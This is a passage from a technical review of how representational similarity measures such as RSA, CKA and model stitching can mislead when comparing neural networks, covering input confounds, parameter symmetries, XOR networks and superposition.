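The correction would also miss the pixel in Dujmović and colleagues' experiments. One pixel hardly changes the pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs, and moving a bright pixel by one place changes that distance about as much as moving it across the whole image. $K^0$ therefore barely reflects the geometry of the pixel positions. Removing that geometry would require a table built from the positions, which researchers can build only if they already suspect that the pixel matters.

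The correction can also remove real agreement. If two networks both pass their input on unchanged, they share every feature, but subtracting $K^0$ leaves nothing to compare.

### Test inputs that separate the properties

The more direct solution is to change the inputs. Adding red circles and blue squares lowers CKA between the shape network and the colour network from 1 to 0, and removing the pixel similarly showed that the pixel networks relied on it. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers must manipulate images in this way when using RSA to compare networks with people.

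*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives the more general principle that data agreeing with a claim support it only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. A comparison that uses only red squares and blue circles would find high similarity even if one network responded to color and the other to shape, so this result is not evidence that the networks respond to the same property.

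This method also requires researchers to already suspect a particular property. Natural photographs have too many properties and combinations of properties to vary them all. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that removes every such confound. They suggest testing on a wider range of datasets and using "controversial stimuli", images chosen because different models make conflicting predictions about them. A score that stays high across many such tests is better evidence of a shared property, although it rules out only the alternatives that the tests could distinguish.

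Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the choice of inputs matters in practice. They studied vowels because acoustics offers an independent standard for how vowels should be arranged, with each vowel's position given by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They compared how well 27 representations of speech matched this arrangement across 15 languages, to find out how much better pre-trained audio models did than simple, unlearned spectral features.

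The pre-trained models had an advantage of 0.0545 on RSA, but two analysts who each picked five English vowel categories at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the advantage itself. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the average advantage by only 0.005. The pre-trained models scored higher on RSA, CKA and Procrustes similarity by similar amounts, between 6.7% and 9.4% of the range from untrained networks to a perfect match.

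Coarse input categories also made weak representations look better than they were. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03.

The paper's slogan, that what you compare matters more than how you compare it, holds for the size of the advantage but not always for the ranking of models. With 14 English vowel categories, the rankings of trained models and spectral features had a correlation of 0.84 between two random selections of inputs, but only 0.64 between RSA and Procrustes similarity on the same inputs. With five categories, the correlation between selections fell to 0.31.

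The result about which categories to include comes from English alone, and it compares networks with an acoustic reference, not with each other. The underlying reason is more general, though. A score's invariances describe what happens after the similarity table is computed, but researchers choose the inputs before then.

### The defence that geometry is a different question

Some researchers would reply that representational geometry was never meant to identify input properties. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "similar representations" to mean only similar geometries. A stronger defence is that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system, not from its connection to the outside world. On this view, often called holism, two systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition.

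Holism doesn't remove the modulation effect. The shape network and the colour network have the same geometry on one set of objects and unrelated geometries on another, so a holist still has to say which set counts. A holist also can't express a difference that many scientists want to study, such as whether a visual system recognises objects by shape or by shininess.

The weaker version of the defence seems right, but it grants the main point, that RSA and CKA don't show whether the networks respond to the same properties. They can compare geometry well, which is useful for learning what a later stage could read out from these inputs. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, similarly distinguishes the patterns of activity that carry information from the content they carry, and argues that RSA is limited as a way to match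 content.

RSA can still help to test a specific hypothesis. Researchers can work out the geometry that, say, a response to brightness would produce, then compare it with the observed one. Grujičić describes a study in which Ramírez and colleagues used this approach to test whether neurons in a face-selective area of the human brain prefer a single view of a face or respond alike to mirror-image views. With correlation distance, the data fit the first hypothesis better, but with Euclidean distance they could not distinguish the two, so even the test of a clearly stated hypothesis can depend on the choice of distance.

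### Equivalent codes with different geometries

A difference in geometry also does not imply that two networks encode different properties, because networks can encode the same property equally well with different geometries. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* for inputs with a symmetry, such as directions around a circle, where no direction is special.

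Their simplest network has four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If all four preferred directions rotate together by any angle $\varphi$, a linear readout can still recover the input perfectly. But for test inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the activations for neighbouring inputs have an inner product of $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. This is 0 when $\varphi=0$, where each input activates one neuron, and 0.5 when $\varphi=45°$, where each input activates two. The Gram matrices for these two versions give a value of 0.82 for both linear CKA and Procrustes similarity.

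The two versions are equivalent for recovering the direction, but not for every task. When $\varphi=0$, a linear readout can separate the horizontal inputs (0 and 180 degrees) from the vertical ones (90 and 270 degrees). When $\varphi=45°$ it cannot, because the activations for the two pairs have the same sum. The lower CKA reflects this difference. But the difference depends on the test inputs. If all four were turned by 45 degrees, a linear readout could separate the two pairs when $\varphi=45°$ but not when $\varphi=0$.

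Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks that learned their own responses. They trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Within each network, neurons came to prefer different rotation angles, and the overall offset of these preferred angles differed between networks. CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91), but a network's offset had no clear relationship with its reconstruction error (correlation 0.03).

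The effect shrinks quickly as more neurons cover the circle. If each neuron responds to half the circle, the inner product between neighbouring inputs can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, about 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with 16. Wide layers can still show the effect if training leaves them with few distinct, active neurons. In some training runs, 15 neurons collapsed into four shared directions, and in others a penalty on activity left only four neurons active. Inputs with more dimensions of symmetry probably need far more neurons to suppress the effect.

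A score could ignore these differences if it were unchanged by the symmetry of the inputs, just as CKA is unchanged by rotations of activation space. Designing such a score generally requires knowing the symmetry, and researchers usually don't know it for natural images.

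## Whether the same geometry means the same computation

A similarity score compares the activations of one layer from each network. It does not measure the weights applied to those activations, so two networks can have the same geometry at that layer and compute different things from it. Two networks can also compute the same outputs from layers with very different geometry.

Three small networks show both cases. As before, $a=(1,1,-1,-1)$ is the colour of the four objects and $b=(1,-1,1,-1)$ is their shape.

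| Network | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| F | $a$ | Colour |
| G | $a$ and $3b$ | Colour (the output weight on the second neuron is zero) |
| H | $b$ | Shape |

The Gram matrices of F, G and H are $aa^\top$, $aa^\top+9bb^\top$ and $bb^\top$. F and G give the same output for every object, but their linear CKA is $1/\sqrt{82}$, about 0.11. G and H compute different properties, and their CKA is $9/\sqrt{82}$, about 0.99.

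G is contrived because its strongest neuron does nothing. How much such cases matter depends on how many alternative geometries a real network could have and whether training favours one of them.

### Two-layer linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the alternatives for a two-layer network without nonlinear functions. Its output is $W_2W_1x$, and the output weights $W_2$ can undo not only a rotation of the hidden layer $W_1x$ but any invertible matrix $Q$:

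$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x$$

Unlike a rotation, a matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the Gram matrix. The hidden layer can also contain input variation that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights keep it from affecting the output.

This allows almost any geometry. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that places 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories, with one output for each of the hierarchy's 31 nodes. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the table of hidden activations, displayed as an image, showed an elephant. The Gram matrix was highly structured, but its structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

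It is even easier to construct two networks that have the same hidden-layer geometry but compute different functions, because changing only $W_2$ changes the output without changing the hidden layer.

### Solutions that fix the geometry

Either of two extra conditions removes most of this freedom. A minimum-weight-norm solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of any network that solves the task. A minimum-representation-norm solution has the smallest sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights. Braun and colleagues proved that any two solutions of the same kind have the same hidden layer up to rotation and reflection, and therefore a CKA of 1.

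The geometry then reflects the task. Let $T$ be the table of target outputs, with one row per input. If a minimum-representation-norm network fits the targets exactly, the Gram matrix of its hidden layer is

$$XX^\top=(TT^\top)^{1/2}$$

so inputs that need similar outputs tend to have similar hidden activations. For minimum-weight-norm solutions, the geometry also depends on the statistics of the inputs. Even here, the geometry does not fully determine the function, because rotating or reflecting the targets leaves $TT^\top$ unchanged. A network that outputs 1 for red and −1 for blue has the same geometry as one with the signs reversed.

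Braun and colleagues tested how similarity scores change as networks move between different solutions. They repeatedly added random noise to the weights, then returned to a solution by gradient descent or, for the minimum-norm types, by recomputing the weights directly. The networks had six inputs, 16 hidden neurons and two outputs, and each walk lasted 100 steps. When a comparison involved a network without a norm constraint, the RSA score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The score between two minimum-norm networks stayed constant, but it was below 1 if one minimised the weight norm and the other the representation norm. The success of linear regression from one hidden layer to another also depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched.

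They then asked what might push a network towards a minimum-norm solution. Good performance on new data does not, because it depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, for the same reason. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\|X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2\right)+\text{constant}$$

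where $X$ again holds the hidden activations. The hidden activations multiply any noise in the output weights, and the output weights multiply any noise in the first layer's weights. The sum in brackets is exactly what a minimum-representation-norm solution minimises. In network G, a small error in the zero weight would let shape leak into the output, and the leak would add nine times as much squared error as an equal error in the colour neuron's weight. Simulations that averaged over 500,000 samples of noise agreed with the formula.

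Nonlinear networks gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to classify handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. They also took networks trained from eight random starts and rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added useless ones, without changing the outputs. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. The difference was smaller for networks with duplicated neurons, because the noise partly averaged out.

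Weight noise is therefore one possible reason why separately trained networks share a geometry. But training may not favor some solutions over others in this way, and Braun and colleagues warn that, without evidence that it does, we shouldn't assume networks with the same function have the same geometry.

### One term for each neuron

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the mathematics to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. If $v_j$ lists neuron $j$'s activations over all the inputs, the Gram matrix is

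$$XX^\top=\sum_j v_jv_j^\top$$

Subtracting the mean from each $v_j$ first gives the centred Gram matrix that CKA uses. The network's output is also a sum over neurons, but it multiplies each $v_j$ by the neuron's output weights, which do not appear in the Gram matrix. A neuron with an output weight of zero therefore adds a term to the Gram matrix but nothing to the output. Two copies of a neuron with opposite output weights cancel in the output, but their terms in the Gram matrix add up.

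If you multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its output weights by 3, the network's output stays the same, but the neuron's term in the Gram matrix is multiplied by 9.

Theiss and colleagues proved that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function affect the hidden layer in only three ways, by adding neurons, duplicating them or rescaling them (or by undoing one of these). They then divided the neurons into two kinds. For ReLU, they grouped neurons by the boundary in input space where they switch on, and added up each group's output weights, scaled by the size of its incoming weights. If the total is not zero, the group is essential, and no change of this kind can remove it. If the total is zero, the group's nonlinear effects on the output cancel and its neurons are auxiliary. The Gram matrix is then

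$$XX^\top=\sum_{\text{essential}}\gamma_\ell f_\ell f_\ell^\top+\sum_{\text{auxiliary}}\gamma_k u_ku_k^\top$$

where $f_\ell$ and $u_k$ are the activation patterns of the two kinds of neuron, and rescaling can give the weights $\gamma$ any positive values.

We can therefore make one network look like another without changing its outputs. We copy the second network's neurons into the first with output weights of zero, then scale down the activations of the first network's original neurons and enlarge their output weights to compensate. If the two networks start with Gram matrices $M$ and $N$, the altered network has Gram matrix $\lambda M+N$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, its similarity to the second network approaches 1.

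### Two ways to compute XOR

Theiss and colleagues illustrated this with the XOR task, in which a network receives two numbers, each 1 or −1, and must report whether they differ. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU neurons from different random starts. The 296 networks that reached almost zero loss fell into six types, which formed two families.

Networks in the diagonal family depend only on the difference between the two inputs, and networks in the anti-diagonal family only on their sum. The most common type in each family computes, up to scale,

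$$\frac{|x_2-x_1|}{\sqrt2}-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt2}-\frac{|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2}$$

A positive output means that the inputs differ. Both networks are right about all four training inputs, but they are different functions. At (0, 0), for example, the first outputs −0.71 and the second 0.71. Their hidden activations are also different:

| Input | Inputs differ? | Diagonal network | Anti-diagonal network |
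|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | No | 0, 0 | 0, 1.41 |
| (1, −1) | Yes | 0, 1.41 | 0, 0 |
| (−1, 1) | Yes | 1.41, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | No | 0, 0 | 1.41, 0 |

Linear CKA between the diagonal and anti-diagonal networks is only 0.20. We can add copies of the anti-diagonal network's two neurons to the diagonal network, with incoming weights three times as large and output weights of zero. The enlarged network still computes the same function as the original diagonal network, but its CKA is 0.30 with the original and 0.99 with the anti-diagonal network.

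Theiss and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA, which they computed by correlating the off-diagonal entries of uncentred Gram matrices. Networks from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated at first. They then added one neuron with no effect on the output, duplicated it and enlarged both copies, which was enough to make a network closely resemble one from the other family.

### How many extra neurons this takes

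The number of extra neurons a network needs depends on what it has to imitate. To imitate another network with the same nonlinear function, it never needs more extra neurons than that network has, regardless of the number of test inputs. A layer with 512 spare neurons could therefore get an RSA score arbitrarily close to 1 with any 512-neuron layer of this kind, without changing what it computes.

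Imitating an arbitrary geometry, such as one measured in a brain, requires a further condition. The $P$ test inputs must be affinely independent, which means that none of them is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1. If $N^*$ is the smallest number of neurons that these changes can reduce the network to, then at any width of at least

$$N^*+\frac{P(P-1)}{2}-1$$

the same function is compatible with RSA scores arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1. The proof covers ReLU and similar functions in networks with one hidden layer. For 10 inputs, 44 extra neurons are enough. For 1,000 inputs the formula gives 499,499, although fewer may suffice for a particular geometry. Affine independence also limits the number of inputs to one more than the input's dimensions, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images. The threat from arbitrary imitation is therefore greatest in studies with wide layers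 and few stimuli.

When the inputs are not affinely independent, a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot produce some geometries. For example, if the inputs are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, a ReLU neuron that is active for both −1 and 1 must also be active for 0, because its pre-activation at 0 is the average of its pre-activations at −1 and 1. The network's geometry therefore cannot correlate positively with one in which −1 and 1 are alike and 0 is different from both.

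These results establish what is possible, and say nothing about how often training produces useless neurons with large activations.

### How small weights restore a unique geometry

As in the linear case, choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes most of the ambiguity. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights, including its bias, have norm $p$ and its output weights have norm $q$. Rescaling can change $p$ and $q$ but not their product, which measures the neuron's contribution to the function. The sum of squared weights, $p^2+q^2$, is smallest when $p=q$. The neuron's term in the Gram matrix, which is proportional to $p^2$, is then proportional to $pq$, so each essential feature is weighted in the geometry by how much it contributes to the output. Auxiliary neurons only increase the sum of squared weights, so their weights shrink to zero.

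Theiss and colleagues proved that the resulting Gram matrix is unique if the essential neurons can produce the function without the auxiliary ones and satisfy a linear independence condition. It then stays the same however many neurons the network has. All six types of XOR network meet these conditions. Minimising the weights of the enlarged diagonal network would remove the copied neurons and return its CKA with the anti-diagonal network to 0.20.

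Many training methods penalise large weights, so this plausibly describes some real networks, but it is unclear how close they come to the minimum. Lampinen and colleagues found very unequal variance for two equally important outputs, which does not look like a geometry weighted by contribution.

### The argument that hard tasks force alignment

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They turn the principle that hard tasks have few good solutions into two groups of theorems about when networks must be alike.

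The first group concerns two adjacent layers. Suppose an affine map turns one network's activations into the other's in each layer, measured before the nonlinearity. Suppose also that the task uses a neuron's nonlinearity, which for ReLU means that some inputs switch the neuron on, others switch it off, and the next layer uses its output. Then the other network must have a neuron with the same tuning, up to scale.

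Networks A and B match up to rotation before a ReLU but not after it. The ReLU bends each network's activations along that network's neuron axes, and afterwards no affine map turns A's activations into B's. Two networks can be aligned both before and after the ReLU only if their activations bend in the same places. If the task requires such networks to use at least 300 of the 400 neurons in a layer, at least 75% of that layer's neurons must have counterparts in the other network.

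The second group of theorems works backwards from the end of the network. If two networks match up to an affine map in their final layer, their neurons must also match in the layer before it, then in the layer before that, and so on. This requires stronger assumptions:

- Both networks use ReLU, or both use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.
- Every layer is minimal, with no redundant neurons.
- Training does not lead to one of a small set of exceptional weight settings where the proof fails.

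An approximate version allows small mismatches, but it also assumes that no layer completely flattens any direction. The permitted error depends on constants that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated.

The first group of theorems is more useful for similarity scores, because a CKA value close enough to 1 implies a good Procrustes alignment and therefore an approximate affine match. So near-perfect CKA in two consecutive layers is much better evidence of shared neuron tuning than near-perfect CKA in one layer, if the task uses the neurons. Nobody yet knows how close to 1 the values have to be in practice.

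### Whether the two results conflict

The theorems do not contradict each other. Theiss and colleagues get their extreme scores by adding neurons that have no effect on the output, and *Contravariance Theory* excludes such neurons by assumption. The conclusions also concern different things, since two networks can have matching neurons but different Gram matrices if one contains more copies of a neuron or scales it differently. Yamins and Nayebi accept this, and show that their theorems hold for RSA and CKA only after a correction that removes the irrelevant part of the geometry. The XOR networks also fit the principle, because XOR is an easy task with only four inputs and leaves room for two very different solutions with two neurons each.

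The disagreement is about which description fits large trained networks. Theiss and colleagues point out that researchers usually build bigger networks for harder tasks. If width grows with difficulty, the range of possible geometries need not shrink, so task difficulty alone cannot explain why networks converge. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the neurons in a layer. They note that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful.

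That evidence is indirect, because steady improvement shows that some of the added neurons are useful, but the theorems require nearly all of them to be. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the share of useful neurons directly, by removing neurons or by retraining networks with narrower layers. Until someone does this for the networks being compared, their minimality is a hypothesis. In transformers, the result about matching neurons applies inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each block but not to the residual stream, where researchers often measure similarity.

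### Stitching one network into another

A more direct test is whether one network can use the other's activations. In model stitching, researchers run an input through the first layers of one network, pass the activations through a small trained map, and feed the result into the later layers of another. Both networks' weights stay fixed. The map is usually affine, so that it can translate between the two activation spaces but cannot do much computation. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the second network was alone, researchers count the two layers as similar.

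Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Two groups later stitched together networks trained on the same task from different random starts with little loss of accuracy, and took this as evidence that successful networks learn similar representations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects stitching with similarity scores by showing that kernel alignment, the idea behind CKA, can bound the error of a stitched network.

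A successful stitch is weaker evidence of shared computation than it seems. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small residual networks to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs, including each network paired with itself, they stitched every residual block of one network into every block of the other. A layer could replace almost any layer at an earlier relative depth in the other network, with accuracy near 90%. They had expected it to fit only its counterpart and perhaps the neighbouring layers. Stitches to or from untrained networks mostly failed, so the trained stitching map was not solving the task by itself.

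One explanation is that the later layers of the second network need only the class of the image, which a late layer of the first network supplies. Another is that the map produces unnatural activations that happen to trigger the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues tested the second explanation by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the ones the second network normally produces. The distances were usually larger than for maps trained to reproduce the normal activations, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than the researchers had predicted, so they left the question open.

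Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together image classifiers with very different biases. They also fed activations from networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data into networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet, and even clustered random noise worked in place of those activations.

If a layer's activations form ten tight clusters, one per class, an affine map can generally move the ten centres to positions that the second network classifies correctly, whatever produced the clusters. This helps explain why stitching succeeded with noise. For the same reason, a network that detects shape can be stitched to one that detects colour if the only objects are red squares and blue circles.

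### Matching activations directly

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) argues that the problem comes from training the map on the task. The paper proposes direct matching, which chooses the map that brings the first network's activations as close as possible to the second network's activations for the same inputs. Finding this map is a least-squares problem and needs no labels.

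They trained ten copies each of a residual network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, then ran two checks. The easier one was to identify a layer as most similar to itself. The harder one was Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers between copies. Guessing would succeed on that test 12.5% of the time for ResNet-18 and 8.3% for ViT-Ti.

| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT-Ti | Other copy, ResNet-18 | Other copy, ViT-Ti |
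|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Stitching trained on the task often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The training must be the cause, because each map started from the direct-matching solution, which never made this error. Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise unusual activations, and concluded that task training tends to produce activations unlike any the second network normally receives. This supports the explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm.

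Direct matching fixes the layer-matching problem in the residual network, but not in the transformer, where every method did poorly. It is also similar to the linear regression that researchers already use to compare representations. Like the similarity scores, it cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together in the test images.

### Inputs that one network cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by changing the images used to fit the map. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations at the stitching layer almost match those for the original image. The second network's activations for the two images may still be completely different.

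They then fit the map on these synthetic images, using the second network's responses to them as targets, and test the stitched network on ordinary images. The map works if the two networks ignore the same differences, because the second network then responds to a synthetic image much as it does to the original. Otherwise, the targets are inconsistent and the map fails.

The shape network responds to blue squares as it does to red ones, so the search could produce blue squares even if the training data contained only red ones. The colour network would respond to them as it does to blue circles, which would reveal the difference between the two networks. Researchers would not need to suspect in advance that colour matters, as they do when they design the test images themselves.

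In their main experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four networks, one at a time, into the same ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the ResNet-18 itself, a copy trained from another random start, a copy that learned most of its features without labels, and a network that relied on a coloured pixel indicating the class. They measured how well the stitched network's predictions agreed with those of the ResNet-18 alone. With ordinary stitching, agreement was high in the deep layers even for the pixel network, and direct matching had the same problem. With the synthetic images, agreement for the pixel network quickly fell to chance, and the four networks' scores declined more steeply the more their training differed from that of the ResNet-18.

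Another experiment added informative pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitching learned to use them, so part of the apparent similarity between the networks came from the stitching map. The synthetic images greatly reduced this effect, often to almost nothing.

Ordinary stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) were functionally similar to normal networks. But the synthetic images showed clear differences between the two kinds of network, and showed that pairs of resistant networks were more alike than any other pairing.

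The repair does not work if the map is trained on the correct labels, because the second network's response to the synthetic images is then not used. The synthetic images are also unnatural, so two networks may respond differently to them but treat all real photographs alike. A low score shows that the networks ignore different things, which may not matter for the images they will be used on. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the method against, and they tested only image classifiers. Synthetic images can also improve CKA. Jones and colleagues computed CKA on images of this kind in 2022, but the result still describes the geometry and not what the later layers do with it.

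### Exchanging one variable at a time

Stitching replaces a whole layer, so a successful stitch does not show which latent features the two networks share. Researchers can test a single feature with an intervention, changing it in the activations and checking whether the output changes as it should.

For a red circle, network B's activations are (0, 1.41), which encode a colour of 1 and a shape of −1. The test replaces B's colour value with the one network A has for a blue square, −1. This changes B's activations to (−1.41, 0), which are its normal activations for a blue circle. CKA is 1 whether B's later layers use colour or only shape. If they use colour, the output should now be the one for a blue circle. If they use only shape, the output stays the same, and the test shows that B encodes colour without using it.

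*Model Alignment Search* (2025) develops this kind of test for features that lie along unknown directions. It learns an invertible linear transformation for each network, so that part of one network's transformed activations can replace the corresponding part of the other's. The transformations work if the receiving network then behaves as though the variable had the transferred value. In counting tasks, for example, the method can transfer the number of items seen so far between networks trained from different random starts.

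This comes closer than any similarity score to testing whether two networks share a latent feature and use it in the same way. Unlike a similarity score, it requires researchers to name the variable and know what the output should be after the exchange. Because the transformations are trained to produce the right behaviour, they could in principle succeed through unnatural activations, as stitching maps do. A successful exchange would be more convincing if it also worked on inputs and values left out of training, and if the resulting activations resembled normal ones.

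## Superposition: shared features with low scores

Two networks can encode exactly the same latent features and still have a CKA near zero. This can happen under superposition if the feature directions overlap differently in the two networks.

Suppose that networks J and K both arrange the same five sparse features as a pentagon, like Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, but in a different order:

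| Feature | Direction in J | Direction in K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 72° | 144° |
| 3 | 144° | 288° |
| 4 | 216° | 72° |
| 5 | 288° | 216° |

Five test inputs each activate a single feature at full strength in both J and K. Anyone who knows a network's five feature directions can tell which feature is active from the direction of its activations. But no neuron in J covaries with any neuron in K, so CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes similarity are all 0. RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation is −1, because features that are neighbours in J are far apart in K, and vice versa.

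The low scores correctly reflect a difference between the linear readouts in J and K. The best linear readout for feature 1 in J also responds to the other features, by 0.31 or −0.81 times as much, because their directions overlap with that of feature 1. The corresponding readout in K has errors of the same sizes but on different features, and the outputs of the two readouts are uncorrelated. Identifying the active feature requires a nonlinear step, such as picking the largest of the five readouts.

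### What CKA compares under superposition

Liu and colleagues worked out the general case for their model of superposition, $y=Az$, in which each column of $A$ is the direction of one of the $n$ latent features in $z$. They assume that the features are uncorrelated, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. If $Z$ has one row of feature values for each of $d$ inputs, the two networks' activations are $X=ZA_a^\top$ and $Y=ZA_b^\top$. With many inputs, $Z^\top Z$ is close to $d$ times the identity matrix, so

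$$\|Y^\top X\|_F^2=\|A_bZ^\top ZA_a^\top\|_F^2\approx d^2\|A_bA_a^\top\|_F^2=d^2\,\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)$$

where $G=A^\top A$. The same step works for the denominator, and CKA becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\|G_a\|_F\,\|G_b\|_F}$$

The diagonal of $G$ holds the squared strength of each feature, and the other entries measure how much each pair of feature directions overlaps. CKA is the cosine between the two networks' $G$ matrices. RSA on inner products has the same limit.

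Superposition lowers CKA only when feature directions overlap differently in the two networks. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the other's, $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the same and CKA is 1, however many features share each neuron.

To see how far it can fall, Liu and colleagues considered networks whose directions are random and independent. Let both networks have $m$ neurons, and let every entry of $A_a$ and $A_b$ come from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each of the $m^2$ entries of $A_bA_a^\top$ is a sum of $n$ independent products, with an expected square of $n$, so the numerator is $m^2n$ on average. In the denominator, $AA^\top$ has $m$ diagonal entries with an expected square of $n^2+2n$ and $m(m-1)$ others with an expected square of $n$, which add up to $mn(m+n+1)$. The expected CKA is therefore about

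$$\frac{m^2n}{mn(m+n+1)}=\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

| Neurons in each network | CKA when both encode the same 1,000 features |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

Procrustes similarity is also low, at roughly 0.27 for 100 neurons. The last row of the table shows that overlap, rather than a shortage of neurons, lowers the score. A network with 1,000 neurons could keep 1,000 features at right angles, but random directions still overlap.

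Simulations with 1,000 features and 16,384 inputs, averaged over 200 random pairs of networks, closely matched the theory. Real networks probably score higher, because similar training may lead to similar overlaps. Liu and colleagues call random directions a worst case for this reason, although J and K show that some arrangements can score even lower.

### Why the features are still recoverable

In general, 100 neurons can't hold 1,000 features without losing some of them, because $y=Az$ gives only 100 equations for 1,000 unknowns. But compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that the unknowns can still be recovered if few of them are active at once.

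Suppose that at most $k$ features are active on any input, and that two different lists of feature values, $z$ and $z'$, produce the same activations. Then $A(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. This is impossible if every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent, so only one list with at most $k$ active features fits the activations.

Practical recovery needs a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires $A$ to roughly preserve the distances between sparse vectors. Small amounts of noise then cause only small errors, and efficient algorithms can recover the features without trying every combination. Random Gaussian directions meet this condition with high probability once the number of neurons reaches some constant times $k\ln(n/k)$. The exact constant is generally unknown, so Liu and colleagues use $k\ln(n/k)$ itself as a rough threshold,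 which is about 46 neurons when 10 of 1,000 features are active.

If both networks meet the condition, exact recovery gives the same feature values for both. Longon and colleagues show that permutation matching on the recovered features then gives a perfect score. If one network merges two features that the other keeps separate, recovery fails for those features, and Liu and colleagues count this as a real difference.

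These guarantees assume that the feature directions are known. Someone who has only the activations must also learn the directions, which is the harder problem that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to solve.

### Pairs that share less and score more

Because compression lowers the score, a pair of networks with fewer shared features can outscore a pair with more. Suppose each network encodes $l$ features and shares a fraction $u$ of them with the other. Only the shared features contribute to the numerator, so the expected CKA for random directions is about

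$$u\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{m_a+l+1}\cdot\frac{m_b}{m_b+l+1}}$$

Liu and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 features each, of which they shared between 70% and 100%. They kept the first network at three times the compressed-sensing threshold and varied the second from one to three times the threshold. If 5% of the features are active at once, that means 449 neurons in the first network and between 150 and 449 in the second. The formula gives:

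| Shared features | Neurons | Expected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 449 and 449 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 449 and 449 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 449 and 150 | 0.20 |

The pair in the last row shares every feature but ranks below the pair that shares 70%. The simulations showed the same kind of rank inversion. Larger differences in width make the inversion worse. For example, two 1,000-neuron networks that share half of their features would score 0.25, compared with 0.09 for two 100-neuron networks that share all of them.

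Under this model, CKA ranks pairs of networks correctly when the pairs have the same numbers of neurons and features and equally unrelated directions. Comparisons between networks of different sizes are riskier. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger networks may look more alike partly because they compress their features less.

### Correlated features

The formula seems to offer some protection against false positives. If two networks share no features, $u$ is 0, so with enough inputs CKA should be close to 0. A score clearly above 0 would then mean that they share some features.

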